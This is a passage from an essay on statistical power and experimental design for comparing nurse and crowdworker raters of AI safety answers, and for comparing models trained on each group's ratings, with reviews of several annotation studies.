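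An analyst who used only the last term, ignoring raters and items, would get a standard error of 1.6 points and calculate a power of 86%. If the two pools were equally accurate, this analyst would find a significant gap about 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

| Raters per pool | Items per rater | Ratings per pool | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 2.8 points | 44% |
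| 30 | 300 | 9,000 | 2.3 points | 57% |
| 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 1.8 points | 78% |
| 180 | 50 | 9,000 | 1.4 points | 95% |

Having the same 30 people rate all 300 items multiplies the ratings by six but raises the power only to 57%. Recruiting 80 people to rate 50 items each gives 78% power with fewer than half as many ratings. Thirty raters per pool can't give more than 68% power, however many items they rate. Similarly, with only 30 items, even an unlimited number of raters would give no more than 45%.

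These figures assume perfect reference labels. If the physicians are right on 90% of items, the 5-point gap will look like 4 points, and the power with 80 raters per pool will fall from 78% to about 67%.

Low power also distorts significant results. In the smallest study in the table, only gaps of 5.4 points or more count as significant, so every significant result in the nurses' favour overstates the true gap of 5. These results average about 7.5 points. A developer who acted only on significant results could pay for an advantage much smaller than it looks.

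Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warned language researchers about this kind of exaggeration. They found that 69% of the human evaluations of language models from a major 2019 conference used 100 items or fewer, and that the most common design had three ratings per item. In their simulations, three workers and 100 items gave 80% power only if the models differed by about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. That is far larger than the 0.05 difference that would matter in the nurse study.

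### How many items to give each rater

If adding a rater cost nothing beyond the ratings themselves, the best design would give each person a single item. In practice, every new nurse also needs half an hour of paid practice, which costs 37.50 dollars, as much as ten ratings. The most economical number of items per rater balances the two costs:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of adding a rater}}{\text{cost of one rating}} \times \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_r^2}}$$

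With the figures above, this is the square root of 10 × 31.25, or about 18 items. The imaginary developer plans on 60 items each, which costs about 39% more for the same precision. But if finding and setting up each nurse costs another 200 dollars, the best number of items rises to about 45, and using 60 costs almost the same. Longer sessions also leave room for repeated items and attention checks.

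### Why items are a sample too

Most researchers know that the people in a study are a sample, but they took longer to see the items as a sample too. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, trace the idea to a 1964 article by Coleman and credit an influential 1973 paper by Clark with spreading it among psychologists who study language. A psychologist who tests people's memory for 20 nouns and 20 verbs wants to learn about nouns and verbs in general, but those 20 nouns might happen to be easy to remember.

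Frossard and Renaud illustrate the danger with an absurd experiment. Many laboratories time people's reactions to pictures and test whether the reactions depend on a picture's file size being an odd or even number of bytes. In any one set of pictures, the even-sized ones will be slightly easier or harder by chance. With enough participants and an analysis that ignores the sampling of pictures, nearly every laboratory will report a significant effect, half in each direction. Adding participants makes the problem worse, because each laboratory then measures the chance difference more precisely.

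Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests ignoring one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) described this problem to a field that had mostly ignored it, and used well-known datasets to show how to analyse people and items together.

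Whether to treat the raters or the items as a sample depends on the claim. If the developer cared only about these 300 questions, the item term would disappear from the formula. If the contract guaranteed that the same 30 nurses would do all future ratings, their differences from other nurses would not matter either. But the developer's claim is about whichever nurses the agency sends and whatever questions the public asks, so both terms stay.

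### The matching analysis

The analysis has to account for the same sources of variation as the formula. The usual tool is a mixed-effects model with crossed random effects. "Random effects" means that the model treats raters and items as samples and estimates how much they vary. "Crossed" means that the same items recur across raters, and the same raters across items. For rater *r* and item *i*, the model is

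$$\text{score}_{ri} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{pool}_r + a_r + b_i + c_i\,\text{pool}_r + e_{ri}$$

The variable "pool" is ½ for a nurse and −½ for a crowdworker, which makes β₁ the gap between the populations. The term *aᵣ* is how far a rater is above or below the average for their pool, *bᵢ* is how easy the item is, *cᵢ* is how much the gap on that item differs from the average gap, and *eᵣᵢ* is the remainder. In the statistical language R, with the lme4 package, the model is one line:

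`lmer(score ~ pool + (1 | rater) + (1 + pool | item))`

Leaving out a term can change the result. Judd and colleagues describe published analyses that treated shared items as if each person had a separate set, which amounts to ignoring differences between items. An analyst might also include the difficulty term *bᵢ* but omit *cᵢ*, which assumes that the nurses' lead is the same on every item. Frossard and Renaud describe a similar oversimplification. Fisher and colleagues retracted a 2015 article on makeup and hormone levels solely because a fuller model seriously changed the significance of the main result.

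Since each score is either right or wrong, a statistician might prefer a logistic version of the model, which estimates the gap in log-odds. The developer would then have to convert the result to percentage points before comparing it with the 3- and 5-point thresholds. It may also help to let the rater variance differ between pools, because licensed nurses may be more alike than people on an open platform.

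#### Resampling whole raters

Resampling, or bootstrapping, is a useful check that relies on fewer assumptions:

1. Draw 100 nurses at random from the 100 in the study, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Every nurse drawn brings all of their ratings.
2. Do the same with the crowdworkers.
3. Calculate the gap in accuracy.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

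Drawing individual ratings instead would separate each nurse's ratings from one another and hide the differences between nurses, just as the faulty analysis that gave an estimate of 86% power did.

Resampling raters alone leaves the items unchanged, so it misses the variation from the choice of items. In the study with 30 raters per pool, it would give a standard error of about 2.6 points instead of 2.8. Resampling raters and items at the same time, sometimes called the pigeonhole bootstrap, counts the residual variation about three times and would make the interval here roughly 30% too wide. The mixed model is therefore a better choice for the main result. If its interval is much narrower than the one from resampling raters alone, something is wrong with the model.

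### Whether to collect more ratings per item

Research on evaluating models seems to give conflicting advice about how many raters and items to use. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) recommends many ratings of each item. The researchers fitted simulations to existing ratings of offensive tweets and toxic comments. They then checked how much data a test needed to distinguish a simulated model that matched the human ratings from a distorted version. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. With 1,000 items, a test based on the models' average error needed at least 25 ratings per item.

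Steen and Markert concluded nearly the opposite. They found that, for ranking summarisation systems, it was better to rate many summaries once each than fewer summaries several times each.

The difference comes largely from the outcome being measured. Homan and colleagues define average error by comparing a model's average response to each item with the average human response. Noise in those averages makes the error noisy too, so extra ratings of the same item help directly. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. Steen and Markert wanted only an overall average for each system, which doesn't require a precise score for any one summary.

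The developer's outcome, the accuracy of single ratings, is also an overall average. In the example with 30 raters per pool, each item gets five ratings from each pool. Spreading the same ratings over 1,500 items, with one nurse and one crowdworker for each, would raise the power only from 44% to 47%, too small a gain to justify having the physicians label five times as many items. The advice from Homan and colleagues would apply if the developer wanted to know how closely each pool's split of opinion matched that of parents. Testing a majority vote of five crowdworkers would also require at least five crowd ratings per item.

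Homan and colleagues also assumed that ratings of different items were independent, as if nobody rated more than one. Pandita and colleagues, the same four researchers, dropped this assumption in a later study that tracked raters across items. Using the DICES data, they again compared a good simulated model with a damaged copy. With 30% of the copy's responses altered and 5,000 ratings, 40 for each item, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for every item and 0.045 when they kept each rater's answers together.

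The contrast was much greater with 20% of the responses altered. A test that ignored who gave each rating needed 25,000 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy. When the simulation tracked raters across items, no number of ratings up to the maximum of 50,000 was enough. In the toxicity data, also with 20% of responses altered, keeping each batch of comments together with its raters raised the required number of ratings from 1,000 to 5,000 for accuracy and from 1,000 to 2,500 for average error.

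A developer comparing populations of raters can't copy the numbers from these studies, because both compared models, and their numbers depend on how badly the researchers damaged the second model and how much people disagree about toxicity. The need to keep track of raters still applies, and it probably matters more when comparing populations. When the same people judge two models, a harsh rater lowers both scores and much of the harshness cancels out, whereas in a comparison of nurses with another group, a careless nurse lowers only the nurses' score.

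### Enough raters for the developer's decision

The power calculations so far have been for detecting any gap at all, but the developer plans to move on to the next stage only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the nurses' advantage lies above 5 points, the smallest effect of interest. If the true advantage were exactly 5 points, the study would meet this requirement only 2.5% of the time, however large it was.

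The developer had planned 100 raters per pool, each rating 60 of 600 items. With the variances above, this gives a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval of about 3 points either way. The study would have a 91% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. But if the nurses were truly 8 points ahead, the whole interval would lie above 5 points only about half the time.

Raising that chance to 80% takes about 250 raters per pool. With that many raters, there would also be an 80% chance of a clear result in favor of the crowd platform if the pools were equally accurate, because a difference of 0 is as far below the lower threshold of 3 as a difference of 8 is above the upper threshold of 5. The ratings would cost $67,500, five sixths of it for the nurses.

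The two pools can differ in size. The formula's first and last terms each add a part for nurses to a part for crowdworkers, and the crowdworkers' part is cheaper to reduce. When a nurse costs five times as much as a crowdworker, the most economical ratio is the square root of five, or about 2.2 crowdworkers per nurse. A study with 185 nurses and 410 crowdworkers would be as precise as one with 250 of each, and its ratings would cost about $60,000.

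That may still be more than the answer is worth. If nurses are 8 percentage points more accurate and each wrong label costs 60 dollars, a nurse's rating saves an average of 4.80 dollars in errors and costs 3 dollars extra, a net gain of 1.80 dollars. The study would recover its cost only after about 33,000 further ratings, unless its own ratings are useful for training. A developer who needs just a few thousand ratings might reasonably accept a less certain answer.

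### Estimating the variances with a pilot

All these calculations depend on three variances that the developer doesn't know yet. Card and colleagues published estimates from existing datasets that can serve as rough starting values. In their two simulation scenarios, the difference between models had a standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.11 across workers and 0.13 or 0.14 across items, on a scale from 0 to 1. But those figures are for differences between models on rating scales, so a pilot with nurses and crowdworkers would be a much better guide.

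Suppose the developer recruits 20 nurses and 20 crowdworkers through the same channels as in the main study, and all 40 rate the same 50 items. The 2,000 ratings cost 4,500 dollars. A mixed model can estimate all three variances at once, but the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand:

1. **Residual variance.** Take the variation left in the scores after allowing for each rater's average and each pool's average on each item. Suppose it is 0.2.
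2. **Rater variance.** Calculate each person's accuracy, and then the variance of these figures within each pool. Suppose it averages 0.0104. Chance alone would produce 0.2/50 = 0.004 even if everyone were equally good, so the rater variance is 0.0064.
3. **Variance of the per-item gap.** For each item, subtract the crowdworkers' accuracy from the nurses'. Suppose the variance of these 50 gaps is 0.0425. Chance contributes 2 × 0.2/20 = 0.02, which leaves 0.0225.

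Skipping the subtractions would make raters and items look more variable than they are. The opposite mistake is to trust an estimate of zero. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rate 200 conversations on 18 qualities. In a model with no term for individual raters, the estimated variance between conversations was zero on 17 of the qualities. In a model with crossed effects for raters and conversations, it was above zero on all 18. The researchers attribute the zeros to some raters being harsher than others. But Krippendorff's alpha doesn't correct for harshness either, and it showed agreement on every quality, so the software may have failed to fit the first model properly. A hand calculation would help to catch such a failure.

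Even a well-run pilot gives imprecise estimates. With 20 people per pool, the standard deviation between raters could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 12 points. In the earlier example with 300 items and 50 ratings per person, 80% power would then require between 57 and 142 raters per pool, with a best estimate of 86. A study planned around the best estimate has roughly an even chance of being too small. A more cautious developer could plan for a rater variance that the true value has only a 20% chance of exceeding, which here requires about 106 raters per pool.

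The size of gap to plan for should come from the buying decision, as before, and not from the pilot. The pilot's estimate of the gap would be uncertain by nearly 8 points either way, so a true lead of 5 points could easily show up as 12 points or as a small deficit. A developer who then planned for a 12-point gap would recruit far too few people.

In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) propose a different way to decide how many raters an item needs. They repeatedly draw random sets of three, four, five or more raters per item from existing ratings, and look for the smallest number at which the agreement score stops varying much. This helps researchers get a stable measure of agreement within one pool, but a stable score doesn't mean the study has enough raters to measure the gap between two pools.

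Before choosing a design, the developer should test it by simulation, as Card and colleagues recommend. A program generates a fake study from the estimated variances and a chosen true gap between the groups, assigns items to raters as the real study would, and runs the planned analysis. It repeats this a thousand times, and the share of fake studies that reach the right conclusion is the power. Unlike the formula, a simulation can include dropouts, uneven workloads and scores that are only ever 0 or 1. The developer can also easily rerun it with higher and lower variances.

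If the study needs more nurses than the agency can supply, the developer can narrow the claim. Judd and colleagues note that more uniform participants and items increase power but limit how far the results apply. A study of paediatric nurses rating only questions about childhood fevers might need far fewer people, but the developer would learn nothing about other nurses or about questions on adult medicine.

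## Training models on each group's ratings and comparing them

If the nurses pass the accuracy test, the developer will train models on both pools' ratings and ask physicians to look for harmful answers. A sound comparison needs several models per pool. Training only one per pool would be cheapest, but each model would come from a single sample of raters and a single training run, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

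### Building the two arms

The developer can build the arms like this:

1. Fix the starting model, the questions, the pairs of answers and the training algorithm.
2. Give each crowdworker the same 60 items as one of the nurses, so that both datasets cover the same items equally often.
3. Divide the nurses at random into subpools, and group the crowdworkers to match, so that each nurse subpool has a partner that rated the same items.
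4. Train a separate model on each subpool's ratings, and train extra models on one subpool with different seeds.
5. Train control models on shuffled labels.
6. Give each pair of partner models its own set of new test questions, and have the physicians judge the answers blind.
7. Calculate the gap for each pair, and work out the margin of error from how much these gaps vary.

The developer can match the datasets by number of ratings or by cost. The nurses' 6,000 ratings cost $22,500, which would buy 30,000 crowdworker ratings. To match the datasets by cost, the developer has to recruit more crowdworkers and can keep only the questions the same, not the number of ratings per item.

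Matching by cost also makes it harder to train both models the same way. One pass through the crowdworkers' 30,000 ratings involves five times as many updates to the model as one pass through the nurses' 6,000. To match that number, the nurses' model would have to train on each rating five times. It is fairer to tune the length of training separately for each arm.

Both arms should also get the same tuning effort. If the settings make no real difference and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 attempts will beat the average by about 1.6 points, and the best of three by about 0.8. The developer should try the same 12 settings on both arms and choose among them using questions the physicians have labelled. The developer should then discard those runs and score each arm on new runs with new seeds, so that the scores don't depend on a lucky attempt.

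### Why more seeds are not enough

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how misleading a single training run can be. They were training language models to reason in Greek, and accuracy did not improve. For several weeks they blamed the training text and built five more collections. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

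They then calculated how many seeds each arm would need for a 90% chance of detecting a gap of Δ points, if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

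The effect of the seed also depends on the model and the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models in five ways, using three seeds and the same examples each time. The typical spread between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 on its agreement score, so a developer should measure the spread in its own setup.

Both studies kept the training data fixed while they changed the seed. A comparison of populations also has to allow for the draw of raters. Suppose a model's score is the percentage of its answers that the physicians find safe. A new draw of 100 raters would change it with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a new seed with one of 1 point, and new test questions with one of 1 point. If each arm has *P* separate pools of raters and *M* models, the standard error of the gap is

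$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{1.5^2}{P} + \frac{1^2}{M} + \frac{1^2}{M}\right)}$$

| Design for each population (illustrative) | Pools | Models | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, one seed | 1 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| One pool, eight seeds | 1 | 8 | 2.2 points |
| Four pools of the original size, two seeds each | 4 | 8 | 1.3 points |
| Eight pools of the original size, one seed each | 8 | 8 | 1.0 point |

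Goyal and colleagues used the first design for their toxicity detectors. Adding seeds lowers the standard error a little, but even an unlimited number would leave it at 2.1 points, because every model would still learn from the same 100 nurses or the same 100 crowdworkers.

The second design also makes the result look more precise than it is. An analyst who looks only at the spread between the eight seeds will calculate a standard error of about 0.7 points, when the correct figure is 2.2. Even if the two populations gave equally good feedback, this analyst would report a significant difference about half the time.

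Recruiting eight pools of the original size from each group would solve the problem, but ratings from 800 nurses and 800 crowdworkers would cost $216,000. Splitting the existing 100 nurses into eight subpools of 12 or 13 costs nothing extra, but the standard error stays at 2.2 points. Each subpool's average is much noisier than the whole pool's, and averaging the eight only reduces the noise to the whole pool's level.

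Splitting the nurses into subpools makes the rater variance measurable. Suppose the scores of models trained on different subpools have a variance of 20, while those of models trained on one subpool with different seeds have a variance of 2, with each model tested on new questions. The remaining 18 comes from the draw of nurses. A pool eight times as large would have about an eighth of that variance, or 2.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the two variances had been nearly equal, the draw of nurses would hardly matter, and the developer would have little reason to recruit more.

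Each subpool model is trained on only about 750 ratings, and the nurses' advantage may be larger or smaller with 6,000. The developer should therefore also train some models on the full datasets, and use the subpools to judge how much the result might change with a new sample of raters.

### Training on shuffled labels

A model can change during training even if the labels contain no information about which answer is better. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines how language models can improve when they train on random rewards. In one experiment, two versions of OLMo-2 trained on the same answers and random rewards, but the outcomes differed. A control trained on random labels therefore has to start from the same model as the models trained on the two groups' ratings, since a result from another model may not apply.

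The control arm goes through the whole training procedure with scrambled labels. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) repeated its training method on permuted labels, so the control received as much training as the real model, but from data that contained very little information.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) recommends scrambling scores by shuffling the real ones among answers to the same prompt, because newly drawn random scores do not have the same ties and spread. The developer can do something similar by tossing one coin per item and, on heads, swapping A and B in every rating of that item. This preserves the level of agreement among raters but removes the information about which answer is safer. If nine of ten nurses chose A, nine of ten will still appear to have chosen the same answer, but half the time it will be the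 one they rejected.

Suppose 90% of the starting model's answers are safe. After training, the figure is 92% with shuffled labels, 94% with the crowdworkers' ratings and 95% with the nurses'. Training itself accounts for 2 of the 5 points gained with the nurses' ratings, and the ratings account for the other 3. If the crowdworkers' model had also scored 92%, there would be no sign that it had learned anything useful from their choices.

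A single shuffle may do unusually well or badly by chance, so the control needs repeating. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shuffled the human preference weights ten times in each of four combinations of model and dataset. The real weights improved the models' ability to separate preferred answers from rejected ones more than any of the 40 shuffles did. In a single combination, beating ten shuffles is only moderately strong evidence, because the real weights would come first by chance one time in 11. With 19 shuffles, that falls to one in 20.

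#### Checking that the arms can reveal a difference

If the models trained on nurses' ratings and on crowdworkers' ratings turn out equally safe, either the two groups give equally useful feedback or the experiment is too insensitive to tell them apart. The developer can test the experiment's sensitivity by deliberately adding errors to the nurses' data. If nurses are right 80% of the time and crowdworkers 75%, reversing a random one in 12 of the nurses' choices lowers their accuracy to 75%. If models trained on the altered data are as safe as those trained on the original, the experiment can't detect a 5-point accuracy gap caused by random errors.

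That could well happen. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets, and reward models trained on the altered data kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy on held-out pairs.

The developer can check for errors that raters share by simulating populations of raters. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) outlines a simulation that mixes two types of annotator, who judge offensive tweets differently, in different proportions and trains a model on each mixture. The developer could simulate a population that always misses one kind of danger and check whether models trained on its ratings miss it too.

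### How the gap changes with more ratings

A single comparison shows which group's ratings produce the better model at one dataset size. Researchers can plot a learning curve, which is the trained model's score against the number of ratings, to see whether more crowd ratings could make up the difference.

| Number of ratings (illustrative) | Nurses | Crowdworkers, if most errors are random | Crowdworkers, if they share many errors |
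|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 92.0% safe | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 1,500 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| 6,000 | 94.5% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 18,000 | not collected | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| 30,000 | not collected | 95.0% | 92.5% |

If most crowd errors are random, 18,000 crowd ratings do as well as 6,000 from nurses and cost $13,500 instead of $22,500. The crowd platform is then the better buy, even though the nurses' ratings do better at every number of ratings where the two can be compared. If the crowdworkers share many errors, their curve levels off at 92.5%, and the nurses' curve passes that level with fewer than 1,500 ratings. The two patterns look almost the same at 750 ratings, so a small experiment could not distinguish them.

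The smaller datasets should contain complete sets of ratings from fewer people, because a developer with less money would hire fewer raters. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes an experiment like this, with reward models retrained on labels from 10, 25, 50 and 100 annotators. Smaller groups produce more uniform labels, so a dataset can show less disagreement than exists in the population it came from.

The effect of adding data also depends on the test. Shen and colleagues found that doubling one safety dataset improved a reward model's accuracy on similar pairs by 2.4 to 4.7% on average, the largest gain among the four datasets. On a broader benchmark, adding data often made no difference and sometimes made the reward model worse. They recommend reporting how much better a model performs when trained on a full dataset than on 10 to 25% of it. The developer could make this comparison with little compute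 by using reward models, although their accuracy is only a rough guide to how safe the policies will be.

Each point on the curve needs several runs. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), researchers trained a model on seven amounts of data, from 50 to 5,000 examples, for each of 30 tasks. Repeating this with two other seeds hardly changed the curve for the median task. But the curves for a few tasks could still have changed a lot, and the developer's single task could be like one of those.

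### How much a change of screen can do

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) varied the rating interface but recruited everyone from the same population, so their results provide a useful scale for judging population effects. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five versions of a task that involved marking tweets that contained hate speech or offensive language. One version asked about both on a single screen. Two others put the two questions on separate screens for each tweet, in opposite orders. In the last two, people judged all their tweets for one quality and then went through them again for the other.

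All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet in each version. The share of labels marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%, and the share marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%. Both shares were lowest in the single-screen version.

The researchers then trained BERT, an older language model, on each version's labels, with ten seeds per version. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the quality in question and its accuracy on tweets without it. On a test set with labels from all five versions, the averages ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. In their later course, Eckman and colleagues describe this as a gain of 2 percentage points from changing the instrument alone.

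That may overstate the interface's effect. Each version was used by about 180 different people, so the differences between models reflect who was in each group as well as the layout, and the ten seeds cannot separate the two. A sixth group using one of the existing versions would have shown how much two similar groups differ when the interface is the same. The combined figure is still a useful warning for the developer. If nurses and crowdworkers used different websites and their models differed by 2 or 3 points, the gap would be no larger than the one Kern and colleagues found between groups from the same population.

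They also tested every model on every version's labels. Models did not do better on labels from their own version, so the choice of test labels did not systematically favour any of them. But *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which compares original and corrected labels for driving images, found that models generally scored best when the training and test labels came from the same source. The developer avoids this by having physicians judge both arms.

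### Seven models trained on the same people's ratings

Ali and colleagues trained language models on different groups' feedback. Their 1,095 participants each rated five answers to questions about gender, scoring every answer on five qualities. A model without safety training wrote the answers, so many were offensive. The 1,095 participants exclude about a quarter of the people originally recruited, who failed attention checks or other quality checks.

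The researchers compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. They turned the ratings into pairs of better and worse answers and used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

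| Comparison | Outcome | Pooled difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.001 |

Some technical choices had effects at least as large as the gender difference. Training on everyone's five-point toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. Collapsing the scale to agree or disagree reduced that benefit by 0.044, and replacing individual ratings with a majority vote reduced it by 0.084.

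#### What the p-values cover

The researchers combined the seven results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to pool trials. It allows for uncertainty in each model's score and for real differences between the models. Each model had its own training run, so chance variation in training also adds to the differences between models, and the p-values partly account for it.

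They do not cover chance differences in which raters were sampled, and all seven models in an arm share the same raters. If an unusual sample shifted all seven in the same direction, the shift would look like consistency in a meta-analysis. The p-value of 0.002 implies a standard error of about 0.011. If using a new sample of women and men typically moved the gap by a further 0.014, the p-value would rise to about 0.05. For the gap to move that much, each group's sample would need to shift its models' toxicity by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes no repeat with different raters, so the actual size of this shift is unknown.

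The random draw of answers has the same problem. Each participant rated five answers drawn from about 1,760, so the groups often rated different ones. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, which covered fewer than half the answers. Random assignment prevents a systematic advantage, but any lucky or unlucky draw also affected all seven models.

The study had 748 White participants, enough for five separate subpools, each as large as the whole Black group. Training a separate model on each subpool's ratings would have shown how much the result depends on which White participants supply the ratings.

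The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. These scores are a useful check on chance differences, because training for emotional awareness should not make one group's model consistently better at history or science. The version trained on liberals' ratings scored anywhere from 2.8 points higher to 2.7 points lower than the version trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference averaged almost zero over the seven models. An experiment with only one of the seven could therefore have found a sizeable effect in either direction.

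#### Better feedback or different feedback

The gender result is evidence that differences in ratings carry over to models, but it is weaker evidence that women give better feedback. Low toxicity alone doesn't make a model better, since a model that refused every question would have none. Participants rated answers for helpfulness, but the researchers compared the groups' models only on toxicity and emotional awareness, so the less toxic models may also have been less helpful.

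The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret because Black and conservative participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, yet models trained on the first two groups' ratings scored lower. This is possibly because generous raters give fewer low scores, which leaves DPO with less contrast to learn from. The gap would then reflect how people used the scale rather than how well they recognised emotions.

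The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have contributed. Two experts checked it on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time. Random mistakes in the other 15% would only add noise to the results, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models' ratings tend to be closest to those of White people. If GPT-4o-mini shares that tendency, it could favour the models trained on White participants' ratings. Ali and colleagues could have tested this by asking new Black and White participants to judge the models' answers.

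### Specialists and crowdworkers labelling the same sentences

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* is closer to the nurse study in one way, because an expert and crowdworkers labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, as did students and a language model. In the easier task, they marked which aspects of the restaurant, such as food or service, a sentence praised or criticised. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words that referred to each aspect.

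The researchers trained several models on each set of labels, with five seeds each, and tested them on 924 other sentences. These are the average F1 scores for LLaMA 3.1 8B, the strongest model they fine-tuned:

| Source of the training labels | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

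The expert's labels produced the best model on both tasks, but it beat the model trained on the crowdworkers' labels by less than a point on the easier task and by 6 points on the harder one. This fits the idea that expertise matters most when the task is difficult. A developer might save a lot of money by hiring specialists only for difficult tasks.

But the design favoured the expert. The "expert" group was one doctoral student, who had helped produce an earlier set of labels for these sentences and now revised them, leaving 93% unchanged. The training settings came from a study that had used that earlier set, so they may have suited the expert's labels best. Two other experts wrote the test labels under the same updated guidelines, and all three may have followed similar conventions about where a phrase begins and ends.

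The researchers also combined the crowdworkers' labels by majority vote. On the harder task, if people noticed the same aspect but marked slightly different words, the vote could discard their labels, and the crowd's final dataset contained noticeably fewer labels than the expert's. Training on each person's labels separately might have narrowed the gap without hiring anyone new.

The five seeds don't measure how much the results would change with a different expert or different crowdworkers. Three crowdworkers worked on each batch of 200 sentences, and their average agreement on the harder task ranged from 20 to 62 across batches, on a scale where 100 is perfect. With so much variation between these groups of three, a new crowd could have produced a noticeably better or worse model.

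MultiPref would allow a closer test. *ResponseRank* trains reward models on MultiPref's mixture of expert and crowd ratings, but an experiment could instead train separate models on the experts' and the crowdworkers' choices and test both against labels from a third group. Only 227 people supplied all the ratings, so both groups would be small and the result would still depend heavily on who was in them.
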